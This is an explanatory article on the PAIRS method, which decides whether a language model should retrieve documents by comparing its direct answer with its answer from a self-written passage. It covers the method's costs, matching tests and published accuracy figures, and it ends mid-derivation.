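# Comparing a language model's direct answer with its answer from self-written context to decide when to retrieve

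## Answering from memory or from documents

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a factual question from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Alternatively, a search system can fetch documents for the model to read before it answers. Searching for every question takes time and money and sometimes makes the answer worse, so engineers have looked for rules, called retrieval triggers, that decide for each question whether to search. In *PAIRS*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) proposed the agreement check, a trigger that needs no extra training. The model answers directly, answers again after reading a passage it has written itself, and searches only if the two answers differ.

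### What a model can recall

Researchers call what a model can recall without a document its parametric knowledge, because a model's weights are also called parameters. Recent models have a great deal of it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the rest. To check whether the model could use the fact, they asked about it without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model passed only if it was usually right on all four versions of the question.

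GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but the frontier models could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning at some length. The best models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them far less often. A wrong answer from memory therefore does not show that the fact is missing, since the model might have recalled it if the question had been worded differently. This gives some reason to hope that asking twice, in different ways, is informative.

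### What retrieval adds and what it costs

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents from an outside collection and giving them to the model along with the question. Before any questions arrive, the system usually splits the collection into short chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too. The system then finds the k chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's (k is often three or five) and adds them to the prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

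Retrieval takes time and computing power, and the model must then read several passages instead of one line. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Their formula counts 1 unit for each token the model writes, 0.25 for each token it reads and 500 for each search, in line with typical commercial prices. They ran nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"). With search, the average cost of a correct response doubled from 381.9 units to 765.0. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined to answer only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. Overall, search raised the share of correct responses by only about three percentage points.

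Retrieved passages can also mislead. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave seven models a passage that contained the answer and a second, related passage that did not support it. When the second passage was of a kind that readily leads models to answer, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points, even though the right passage was still in the prompt. For example, a small model was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the model named *Smokey and the Bandit II* after reading a passage that mentioned that film as a popular misconception. A stronger retriever does not solve the problem. The irrelevant passages it returns are more distracting than those from a weak one, presumably because they had to look relevant to be retrieved.

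*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) compares answers with and without retrieval. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from more than one article, retrieval lowered answer quality for over 30% of questions, though many of the changes were small. Retrieval still helped on average. With one 10-billion-parameter model and a language model as judge, the average HotpotQA score was 0.317 without retrieval and 0.525 with retrieval on every question. Always picking the better of the two answers would have scored 0.587, so a trigger could have added at most 0.062. That gain is worthwhile but modest, so much of the case for triggers has to rest on the searches they save.

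### False answers and unsupported answers

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence does not support. This definition covers two failures that need to be separated when discussing retrieval. A model that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia has made a false statement about the world. A model that reads a text about plastic pollution harming marine life and, when asked what harm plastic does, answers that it disrupts recycling in cities has made a claim that is not in the text, whether or not it is true. It is clearer to use "hallucination" only for a false answer stated as fact, and to call an answer that the supplied documents do not back "unsupported". An unsupported answer can be true, as when a model ignores a useless passage and answers correctly from memory,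 and a fully supported answer can be false if the document is wrong.

How well a model answers from memory is a poor guide to how well it stays within a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on the two. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% on memory and 62.1% on documents, while OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on memory and 36.2% on documents. The agreement check is meant to catch hallucination in the narrow sense, because it runs before the system has fetched any document for the answer to follow.

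Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods instead of admitting uncertainty because training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing may raise a model's score and can't lower it.

### Scoring answers and scoring confidence

The tests of retrieval triggers mostly grade short answers by machine. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer after the grader normalises spelling and punctuation. If the accepted answer is "Honeysuckle Rose", "honeysuckle rose." counts as right and "Honeysuckle Rose film" counts as wrong. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. "Honeysuckle Rose film" has a precision of 2/3, because two of its three words belong to the accepted answer, and a recall of 1, because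 it includes both words of the accepted answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. F1 can also give credit to a factually wrong answer. For example, "4 July 1945" scores 0.67 when the right answer is "4 July 1949". Some researchers, including Dado and colleagues, also count an answer as an exact match if it contains the accepted one, so EM figures from different papers are not always comparable.

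Confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. It can come from the model's own stated estimate, from the probabilities it gives to the tokens it writes, or from how consistently it repeats an answer. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports on models that answered only 16 to 29% of the questions in a hard ten-choice exam correctly, while their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. When ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) tested 15 frontier models in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

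Calibration is still not enough for a trigger. A model that gets 30 questions in 100 right and attaches a confidence of 30% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 70 wrong answers from the 30 right ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model with a good calibration score can go on making avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. A trigger does let confidence change what happens next, but it needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

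The usual measure of such separation is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers have 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Ties count as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

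The wording of an answer scores badly on this measure. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key reference missing, and checked the answers for hedges such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gave an AUROC of only 0.56. A system that retrieves only when the model hedges will therefore miss most of the errors, which is why triggers use less obvious signs.

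### When retrieval is worth it

A simple inequality, which Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Decide Then Retrieve*, states what a trigger has to get right. Retrieve when

P(right documents found) × P(right answer given them) > P(right answer from memory).

Some rough figures show how it works. On HotpotQA, a standard search for three passages had a recall of about 62%, which can stand in for the chance of finding the right documents. The models that Amiraz and colleagues tested answered about 80% of their questions correctly when they saw only the right passage. These figures come from different sets of questions, so their product, about 0.50, is only an illustration. Now take a question about a minor footballer's birthplace, which the model would get right from memory with a probability of 0.2. Retrieval raises its chances from 0.2 to 0.5, and the system should search. For the capital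 of France the chance from memory might be 0.98, and by the same arithmetic a search would throw almost half of that away. (In practice it would lose less. A famous fact appears in many documents, so the chance of finding it is above average too.)

The inequality treats retrieval as free. If c is the price of a retrieval divided by the value of a right answer, the model should retrieve only when the left side exceeds the right by more than c. If a right answer is worth ten cents and a retrieval costs one cent, c is 0.1. A question the model would get right from memory with probability 0.45 then no longer justifies a search, because the gain is only 0.05.

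Triggers also use resources. By Xie and colleagues' accounting, one search that returns 1,000 tokens of text uses 750 units, so a trigger that uses 150 units on every question must skip at least one search in five to break even.

The inequality also assumes, for simplicity, that a model with the wrong documents always answers incorrectly, which is far from true. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that strong models answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time when the documents did not contain enough information, though some of those documents may have held part of the answer. Amiraz and colleagues ran a harsher test, giving two small models only irrelevant passages, many of them chosen to distract. Without special training, the models still answered 8 to 40% of questions correctly, depending on the question set.

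Dropping the assumption means adding a term to the left side: the chance that the search fails, multiplied by the chance that the model answers correctly anyway. With the figures above, the search fails 38% of the time. The left side then rises from 0.50 to 0.53 if the model recovers in 8% of those cases, or to 0.73 if it recovers in 62%. The simple inequality therefore underestimates the value of retrieval, and a system that followed it would skip some searches it ought to make. The added term doesn't change the decision for the capital of France, but it can for questions that the model gets right from memory somewhat more than half the time.

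None of these probabilities is known when the question arrives. A system could try to estimate the left side from the wording of the question and the statistics of the collection, such as how rare the question's words are. Dado and colleagues tried several such predictors, and none had a correlation above 0.15 with the actual benefit of retrieval. Predictors that use the retrieved passages did much better, but they can only be applied after the search has been run. The best of them, which also used the answers with and without retrieval, reached 0.89.

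A trigger meant to avoid searches can therefore use only the right side of the inequality. Whatever signal it uses, it in effect estimates P(right answer from memory), which the system compares with some threshold. The agreement check, for example, treats this probability as high enough to skip the search when the two answers match, and as too low when they differ.

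## How the two-answer check works

The agreement check in PAIRS makes this estimate by calling one language model three times before any search. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, without training it further.

### From the question to the decision

Call the question q. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Ask the model q and record its direct answer, a1.
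2. Ask the model to write a passage, p, that answers q.
3. Give the model q and p together and record its context-augmented answer, a2.
4. Compare a1 with a2. If they match, return the answer and stop.
5. If they differ, search the collection twice, once with q and once with p, and take the five closest documents each time.
6. Score each document by its closeness to both q and p, and keep the best three.
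7. Give the model q and those three documents, and return the answer it gives.

By step 7 the system has dropped a1, a2 and the passage, so none of them appears in the final prompt.

All the model calls use three short prompts. The prompt for a1 asks for a concise answer inside answer tags, with no description, and gives "Beijing" as an example. The prompt for p asks for "a detailed passage to answer the given question". It doesn't give the model the option of saying it doesn't know, so a model that knows nothing about the subject will probably write something anyway. The prompt for a2 asks the model to answer based on the context, again inside tags. Step 7 uses the same prompt with real documents as the context, so nothing in the step 3 prompt indicates that the model wrote the passage itself.

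Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to 0, so the model always takes the most probable token. Asking the bare question twice should therefore give the same answer, and any difference between a1 and a2 should come from the passage or the change of prompt. This is only roughly true for a model accessed through a commercial service. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, sent questions twice to eight models through such a service at temperature 0. The answer changed on 7.7% of the repeats, from 2.4% for the most consistent model to 12.3% for the least. Some of the disagreements that trigger a search on such a service would therefore be noise.

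### Two questions traced through the steps

One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a question that compares the birth dates of Am Rong and Ava DuVernay. The model's direct answer is "Am Rong". The passage it writes gives a birth date for each person, and its answer from that passage is also "Am Rong". The answers match, so the system returns "Am Rong", which is correct, without searching. When the researchers ran ordinary retrieval on the same question, the documents gave DuVernay's birth year, 1972, but not Am Rong's, and the model answered wrongly.

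In an invented example where the two answers differ, the model is asked, "Which river runs through Harrowby Mills?" The right answer is the Wend, and the model has only a faint memory of the town. Its direct answer is "the Wend". The passage it writes begins, "Harrowby Mills is a former cotton town on the River Ostle", and goes on to describe the mills and the railway. After reading this passage, the model answers "the Ostle". The answers differ, so the system searches, even though the direct answer was right. Searching with the question finds pages that mention the town and its rivers. Searching with the passage finds articles on cotton mills in the area, because most of the passage is about mills, and one of these articles places the town's oldest mill on the Wend. The model reads the best three documents and answers "the Wend".

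When the two answers differed, the system took this as a sign that the model's memory was unreliable and answered the question from retrieved documents. It didn't have to determine which answer was wrong.

### Deciding whether two answers match

Step 4 is the least specified part of the method. Chen and colleagues accept two answers that are "the same or demonstrating semantic consistency", but they don't describe how they test for this. None of their three prompts is for comparing answers, which suggests they compared strings, though they may have used another tool. The skip rate depends on the test, because a stricter one sends more questions to search.

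The test that takes the least compute normalises both answers and checks whether the strings are identical. Chejarla, who compared a model's answer with answers reached by other routes, ignored capital letters, punctuation and articles, so that "The Wend." matches "wend". This test works for many short answers, but it produces a false disagreement when the two answers use different names for the same thing. *What's in a Name?* (2021), which adds aliases from a knowledge base to the accepted answers in question sets, gives the example of Sun Life Stadium, which is also listed as Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Park and Dolphins Stadium. A system could look up a1 in such a list before comparing it with a2, but only if the knowledge base has an entry for a1.

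Dates cause the same trouble, since "4 July 1949" and "July 4, 1949" are different strings. So do answers at different levels of detail, such as "Yale" and "Yale University". Partial credit for shared words, as in F1, would help with these pairs but not with every pair. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in context but share no words.

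Using different rules for different kinds of answer removes some of these errors. Chejarla's rules compare numbers after stripping units and thousands separators, and compare dates by year, month and day. A missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, although those two dates do not match each other. If a question asks for an exact day, the rule would count "2000" and "1 January 2000" as agreeing, even though "2000" doesn't confirm the day.

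A looser test uses entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round. Two answers count as the same only if each entails the other, so these two count as different. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) describes two ways to run the test. One uses DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The other prompts a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, for the same one-word label.

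Two answers fail a mutual entailment test when one adds information the other lacks. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, had a model answer several times what the capital of Australia is. Several answers correctly named Canberra and then added invented details about its region and history. The plain answer doesn't entail those details, so the test counted answers that agreed on the capital as different, and the measured disagreement was close to its maximum. They fixed this by extracting a short final answer before comparing. The answer tags in PAIRS serve the same purpose. However, the prompt for a1 asks for a "concise" answer and the prompt for a2 omits that word, so a2 may tend to be longer, and a strict test would then find disagreements caused only by the prompts' wording.

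Entailment models also treat some different answers as equivalent. Chejarla checked 200 pairs that a small entailment model had marked as equivalent. He found 175 acceptable (such as "yale" and "yale university"), 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong (such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits). On two sets of short-answer questions, replacing exact matching with this model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method he tested by 1.1 to 2.6 points. A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a test that recognises more paraphrases is not necessarily better at deciding when to retrieve.

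The most flexible option is to ask a language model whether the two answers are equivalent, since the prompt can define what counts as equivalent. *Return or Revise?* (2026) includes such a prompt for grading. It accepts aliases, abbreviations and different date formats, but rejects broader or narrower answers and names that are only related. It also allows a verdict of "ambiguous", which the grader scores as incorrect. A trigger could use nearly the same prompt, with a1 in place of the accepted answer, and search whenever the verdict is ambiguous.

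Such judges are fairly reliable on short factual answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which they grouped answers with about 94% accuracy. A small judge may be enough. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* reports that the judgements of a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 235-billion-parameter judge differed by 1.4% on average. Where they differed, the smaller one was usually stricter and rejected less obvious rewordings. But even a small judge adds a fourth model call to every question. A much smaller classifier is another alternative to string matching. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, used rules from human quiz competitions to train a classifier of less than 1 MB to decide whether answers are equivalent.

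Two answers can agree without being useful, and comparing their meanings won't catch this. If a user asks what year a bridge opened and the model answers "the nineteenth century" both times, the strings match, each answer entails the other, and a judge would call them equivalent, yet neither gives the year. Refusals are a worse problem, because if the model answers "I don't know" twice, a system that follows the procedure literally returns "I don't know" without searching, even though retrieval is meant for such questions. In the audits of model judges, the most common error was treating wordy refusals as different answers. That error would be useful in a retrieval trigger because it leads to a search. It is safer to check for refusals and answers of the wrong type before making any comparison, and to send them straight to retrieval.

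A false disagreement usually causes an unnecessary search, and occasionally the retrieved documents mislead the model, whereas a false agreement makes the system accept an answer that the check has not really tested. A strict comparison is therefore better when wrong answers would have serious consequences, even though it lowers the skip rate.

### Searching after a disagreement

If the answers differ, the system also uses the passage as a search query, because a question is often short and may share little wording with the document that answers it. Chen and colleagues found that most of the right documents in HotpotQA had a similarity to the question below 0.8, and many ranked 20th or lower in a search with the question. A search that returns five documents would miss those. The passage reads more like an encyclopedia article than the question does, so it may be more similar to the right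 document, even if some of its facts are wrong.

PAIRS keeps the two searches separate. Each returns five documents, which makes a pool of ten, or fewer if some documents turn up in both. All the embedding vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Let θ1 be the angle between a document and the question, and θ2 the angle between the document and the passage. The score of the document is

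cos(θ1 + θ2) = s1 × s2 − √(1 − s1²) × √(1 − s2²),

where s1 = cos θ1 and s2 = cos θ2 are the two similarities. The smaller the combined angle, the higher the score.

Suppose an article on the mills of Harrowby has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.7 to the passage. Its score is 0.8 × 0.7 − √0.36 × √0.51 = 0.56 − 0.43 = 0.13. A page for tourists with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.54 − 0.35 = 0.19. The tourist page ranks higher, although both pairs of similarities add up to 1.5.

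This is a little surprising, because Chen and colleagues present the formula as a way to reward documents that align with both the question and the passage. A higher similarity to either one does raise the score, but when the total similarity is the same, the less balanced document scores higher. Raising a similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces the angle by about 11 degrees, while lowering one from 0.7 to 0.6 increases it by less than 8. Swapping the two similarities doesn't change the score, so a document with a similarity of 0.6 to the question and 0.9 to the passage would also score 0.19. If the passage is about the wrong town, a document about that town could therefore outscore a more balanced one.

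Chen and colleagues also tried giving the two angles different weights. They used 5,000 HotpotQA training questions to fit a rule that gives the question more weight as the angle between question and passage grows. The question's weight changes little, from about 0.49 at 30 degrees to about 0.52 at 60. Exact match on HotpotQA rose by 0.2 points. In another variant, a reranker (a model that reads two texts together and rates their relevance) scores each document against the question and against the passage, and the system adds the two scores.

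In *Decide Then Retrieve*, their follow-up to PAIRS, Chen and colleagues measured what share of the right HotpotQA documents reached the final three. With the embedding model that PAIRS uses, the share rose from 61.9% when searching with the question alone to 62.7% with the double search. With another embedding model, it rose from 59.3% to 62.6%. Three earlier methods that put self-written text into a single query reached only 49.9 to 54.1% with the first embedding model, worse than searching with the question alone. Keeping the question as a separate query seems to protect the search from a bad passage, but the double search adds only a small gain.

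### What the check costs

PAIRS triggered retrieval for 75.5% of questions on average, which Chen and colleagues describe as a reduction in retrieval costs of around 25%. That 25% is the share of questions that skipped retrieval. Each triggered question leads to two searches, so the system runs 1.51 searches per question on average, compared with one for ordinary retrieval. It would have to skip retrieval for more than half of all questions to run fewer searches than ordinary retrieval. Model calls also rise, from 1 per question to about 3.8.

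In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) count model calls and retriever calls separately. They note that researchers often overlook model calls, which can cost more than retrieval, especially with proprietary models.

Xie and colleagues' price formula (1 unit per token written, 0.25 per token read, 500 per search) puts both kinds of call on one scale. Suppose that a question with its instructions takes 50 tokens, a short answer 10, the passage 200 and the three retrieved documents 1,000. These lengths are invented, but they are reasonable for this kind of task. The cost of one question is then as follows, leaving out any model that compares the answers:

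| Procedure | Short answers | Passages | Searches | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 1 | 0 | 1 | 773 |
| Agreement check, answers match | 2 | 1 | 0 | 308 |
| Agreement check, answers differ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1,580 |
| Double search without the check | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,485 |

At the skip rate of PAIRS, the check with its double search uses about 1,270 units per question, 64% more than ordinary retrieval. A system that kept the check but searched only with the question would use about 890 units, and would match ordinary retrieval if it skipped the search for two questions in five.

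The comparison looks better for a system that would run the double search anyway. Such a system already writes a passage for every question, so the check adds only two short answers, about 95 units, and lets the system skip the searches and the final answer on about a quarter of the questions. The average total falls from 1,485 units to 1,270. The savings in PAIRS therefore depend largely on reusing the passage for the second search. Without that search, the passage would be used only for the check, and all the units spent writing it would count toward the check.

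Pishehvar and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used disagreement to decide which questions to pass from a small model to one about twelve times its size. The small model had to answer every question ten times before the system could decide whether to pass it on. At the most accurate setting, the system passed on 56% of the questions and cost 39% more than using the large model for all of them. Cutting the number of answers from ten to five made the scheme worthwhile. In PAIRS, the obvious change is to shorten the passage, since its length accounts for most of the cost of the check.

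Writing the passage also makes the user wait. Chejarla measured a median of 0.69 seconds for one model call and 1.13 seconds for three simultaneous calls. PAIRS can't run all its calls simultaneously, because the model needs the passage before it can write the second answer. Suppose that a model writes 50 tokens per second and a search takes half a second. Ordinary retrieval then takes about 0.7 seconds, if reading time is negligible. The check takes 4 seconds to write the passage and another 0.2 seconds to write the second answer, and the model can produce the direct answer while it writes the passage. Even when the system skips the search, the user waits six times as long as with ordinary retrieval. At a skip rate of 24.5%, the check would shorten the average wait only if a search took more than about 17 seconds.

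In *Decide Then Retrieve*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that writing passages adds delay. They replace the agreement check with a trigger based on the direct answer's token probabilities, but keep the double search. When the model skips retrieval, it writes only one short answer. It writes a passage only when a search will use it.

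## What the published tests show

Chen and colleagues tested PAIRS on 47,506 questions from six public sets. NaturalQA and WebQuestions contain questions that people typed into a search engine, TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and SQuAD contains questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain multi-hop questions, which draw on several articles. The searched collections ranged from 431,000 documents for 2WikiMultiHopQA to 21 million for the four simpler sets. Whenever a system searched, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read three documents.

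### Accuracy with and without the check

The table compares four systems by EM. One answers only from memory, and another, ordinary retrieval, runs one search with the question. PAIRS runs its double search only when the two answers differ, and a version without the check runs it on every question. These last two systems differ only when PAIRS skips the search, so the difference between their scores, in the last column, is the effect of the check.

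| Question set | Memory only | Ordinary retrieval | PAIRS | Double search always | Skip rate | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 17.27 | 34.84 | 35.14 | 36.61 | 25.6% | −1.47 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 21.55 | 29.19 | 26.99 | 28.48 | 30.9% | −1.49 |
| NaturalQA | 15.54 | 34.29 | 36.87 | 37.42 | 17.2% | −0.55 |
| WebQuestions | 17.67 | 20.08 | 23.08 | 22.00 | 21.4% | +1.08 |
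| SQuAD | 10.54 | 28.99 | 28.85 | 30.00 | 13.7% | −1.15 |
| TriviaQA | 38.40 | 54.69 | 59.23 | 59.09 | 38.4% | +0.14 |
| Average | 21.16 | 33.68 | 35.03 | 35.60 | 24.5% | −0.57 |

PAIRS scored 1.35 points higher than ordinary retrieval on average. This gain came from the double search, not the check. Running the double search on every question scored 1.92 points higher than ordinary retrieval, and adding the check reduced that gain by 0.57 points. The 1.1-point gain that Chen and colleagues highlight is over the best of three earlier methods that search with self-written text.

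Most of the improvement in retrieval seems to come from choosing documents better rather than from the second search. On four of the sets, Chen and colleagues tried a variant that fetches ten documents with the question alone, then uses both the question and the passage to pick three. It averaged 40.13 EM, against 38.20 for ordinary retrieval and 40.78 for the full double search. A system could therefore have kept about three-quarters of the gain on those sets with one search per question, though it would still have to write the passage.

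The check lowered EM on four sets and raised it on two. The gain on TriviaQA was about 16 questions out of 11,313, which could easily be chance. On WebQuestions it was about 22 out of 2,032. Chen and colleagues attribute this gain to the questions' sparse wording, which often leads a system to retrieve unhelpful documents, so it does better without them. The largest losses were about 187 questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 122 on SQuAD and 109 on HotpotQA. The published average weights each set equally. If every question counts equally, the check lowered EM by 0.84 points, or 400 fewer right answers in all.

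Even so, the check was much better than skipping searches at random. The double search raised the model's score by 14.44 points over answering from memory, so skipping it for a random 24.5% of the questions would have lost about 3.5 points, compared with the 0.57 lost using the check.

Giving the model five documents instead of three made the check look slightly worse. The loss from using it rose to 0.78 points, PAIRS's lead over ordinary retrieval shrank to 0.53 points, and the small gain on TriviaQA became a loss of half a point. Ordinary search with a plain reranker did better than PAIRS on both multi-hop sets (38.56 against 35.14 on HotpotQA, and 31.02 against 26.99 on 2WikiMultiHopQA), though its average over all six sets was a little lower, at 34.57.

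### The questions that PAIRS answered from memory

Chen and colleagues also ran retrieval on the questions where the two answers agreed, for which PAIRS had skipped it. The answers from memory had an average EM of 50.50 on these questions, compared with 53.49 with retrieval. The questions on which the two answers differed scored only 29.61 even with retrieval.

About half of the answers that passed the check failed exact match. Skipping the search still reduced accuracy only slightly, because the model would have got nearly as many of the same questions wrong with retrieval. The check picked out questions on which a search would have helped little, which is a much weaker result than picking out correct answers. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to save searches, but a user who takes agreement as a sign that the answer is correct would be misled about half the time, at least as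 measured by exact match.

The three-point difference is an average over sets whose results varied widely. Dividing the effect of the check on each set by the skip rate gives the effect per skipped question. Retrieval would have raised EM on the skipped questions by about 8 points on SQuAD, 6 on HotpotQA, 5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3 on NaturalQA. It would have made almost no difference on TriviaQA and lowered EM by about 5 points on WebQuestions. An engineer considering the check would need to know which of these sets the users' questions resemble.

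Chen and colleagues don't report how many right and wrong direct answers the check flagged, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Out of 100 questions, the two answers agree on 24.5, and 50.5% of those, or 12.4, are right. The model gets 21.2 right from memory in total, so the other 8.8 right answers are on questions where the two answers differ. That leaves 12.1 wrong direct answers where the two agree and 66.7 where they differ.

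| Out of 100 questions | Answers agree | Answers differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer right | 12.4 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| Direct answer wrong | 12.1 | 66.7 | 78.8 |
| Total | 24.5 | 75.5 | 100 |

On these figures, the check flagged about 85% of the wrong direct answers (66.7 of 78.8) for retrieval, along with about 42% of the right ones (8.8 of 21.2), which did not need it. Treated as a score with only two values, agreement has an AUROC of about 0.72. About half of the accepted answers were wrong, because the model gave almost four wrong direct answers for every right one. If right and wrong direct answers had been equally common, most of the accepted answers would have been right.

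The reconstruction also shows why the check did so much better than random skipping. When the answers differed, the direct answer was right only about 12% of the time and retrieval raised this to about 30%, a gain of 18 points, compared with 3 points when the answers agreed. By the inequality for deciding when to retrieve, a search that costs nothing would have been worth running in both cases. If a search costs between 3% and 18% of the value of a right answer, it is best on average to search only after a disagreement, as PAIRS does.

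These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages across six sets rather than counting questions. Weighting 50.50 by 24.5% and 29.61 by 75.5% gives an overall EM of 34.7, while the true average for PAIRS was 35.03. TriviaQA is probably the main cause of the difference, since it had both the highest skip rate and the highest accuracy. A plain average gives its many agreed answers too little weight, so the table probably has slightly too few right answers in the "agree" column and slightly too many wrong ones.

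A cruder calculation does not need the averaging. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two answers agreed on 30.9% of questions, but only 21.55% of the direct answers were right. Even if every right answer passed the check, at least 30% of the agreed answers were wrong. The same reasoning gives at least 33% for HotpotQA. Both sets include questions that ask which of two people or things came first or is larger, and two independent guesses at such a question agree half the time.

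### The test on numeric answers

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how much hallucinations harm PAIRS. They assumed that a model is more likely to invent numbers, dates and counts than other kinds of fact, so whenever the two answers agreed and contained a number, they sent the question to the double search anyway. The share of questions with retrieval rose from 75.5% to 78.1%, and average EM rose from 35.03 to 35.12. From this small change they concluded that hallucinations have only "trivial effects" on the system.

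The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It changed the treatment of only 2.6% of all questions, or about a tenth of the agreed answers, and didn't correct any wrong names or places. The gain per rerouted question was about 3.5 points, close to the 3 points retrieval would have added to agreed answers in general, so this model may not have been especially weak on numbers.

More fundamentally, the experiment compares one fallible method with another. Suppose a bridge opened in 1921. The model says 1912 from memory and 1915 after a search, because a document gives the year construction began. Both answers score zero on exact match (EM), so the hallucination doesn't count as harm in the experiment. Sending every agreed question to retrieval would have raised average EM by only 0.57 points, although about half of the agreed answers failed exact match. The small gain doesn't make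 those errors trivial, because the change in EM measures how much better retrieval would have done, not how many false answers the user received.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Some answers that failed exact match were certainly right. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) separates right answers that add valid detail from right answers that add invented detail, and exact match rejects both. The accepted answers can also be faulty. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) lists trivia questions that no grader could mark fairly, such as "Who became Prime Minister of Canada in November last year?" and "A Tale of Two Cities?", which is the entire question.

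The published figures don't show how many agreed answers EM wrongly rejected. If one in five of the rejections was wrong, about 60% of the agreed answers would be right instead of 50%. This problem probably affects the comparison with retrieval less, since EM marked both sets of answers. EM may still favour retrieval a little, because a model that has just read a Wikipedia passage is more likely to copy a name in the form that the question writers took from Wikipedia.

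F1 would normally help settle the matter, but some F1 scores in PAIRS are lower than the corresponding exact match (EM) scores. On TriviaQA, the model's answers from memory have an EM of 38.40 and an F1 of 20.25. The agreed answers have an EM of 50.50 and an average F1 of 47.37. Every exact match gets the maximum F1 score, so average F1 can't be lower than EM if both use the same accepted answers. This could have happened if the EM script compared each answer with all the accepted aliases and the F1 script with only one of them.

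The anomaly disappeared when Chen and colleagues retested the same model for *Decide Then Retrieve*. Without retrieval, the model scored an F1 of 49.12 and an EM of 43.24 on TriviaQA. Ordinary retrieval on NaturalQA had an EM of 34.29 in both papers, but its F1 rose from 36.06 in PAIRS to 44.00 in *Decide Then Retrieve*, which suggests they changed how they computed F1. The EM figures in PAIRS are therefore safer to use than the F1 figures.

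The second paper also shows how much the prompt affects accuracy. Its prompt for a direct answer asks for "a single word or phrase" and doesn't mention answer tags. On the five sets that both papers use, EM from memory averaged 22.8, up from 19.9 in the first paper, with the same model and a temperature of 0. The gain on WebQuestions was almost 5 points. That is several times the EM lost by using the check, so a change of prompt could plausibly change how the check compares with the search.

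### What agreement says about the chance of being right

The reconstructed figures come from one model, but the reasoning behind them applies to any model. Let π be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory. Let s be the share of those right answers that the second answer matches, and let c be the share of wrong direct answers that the second answer matches. (This c has nothing to do with the price of a search.) Out of all questions, a share πs then has an answer that is right and passes the check, and a share (1 − π)c has an answer that is wrong and passes. The chance that an answer which passed is right is

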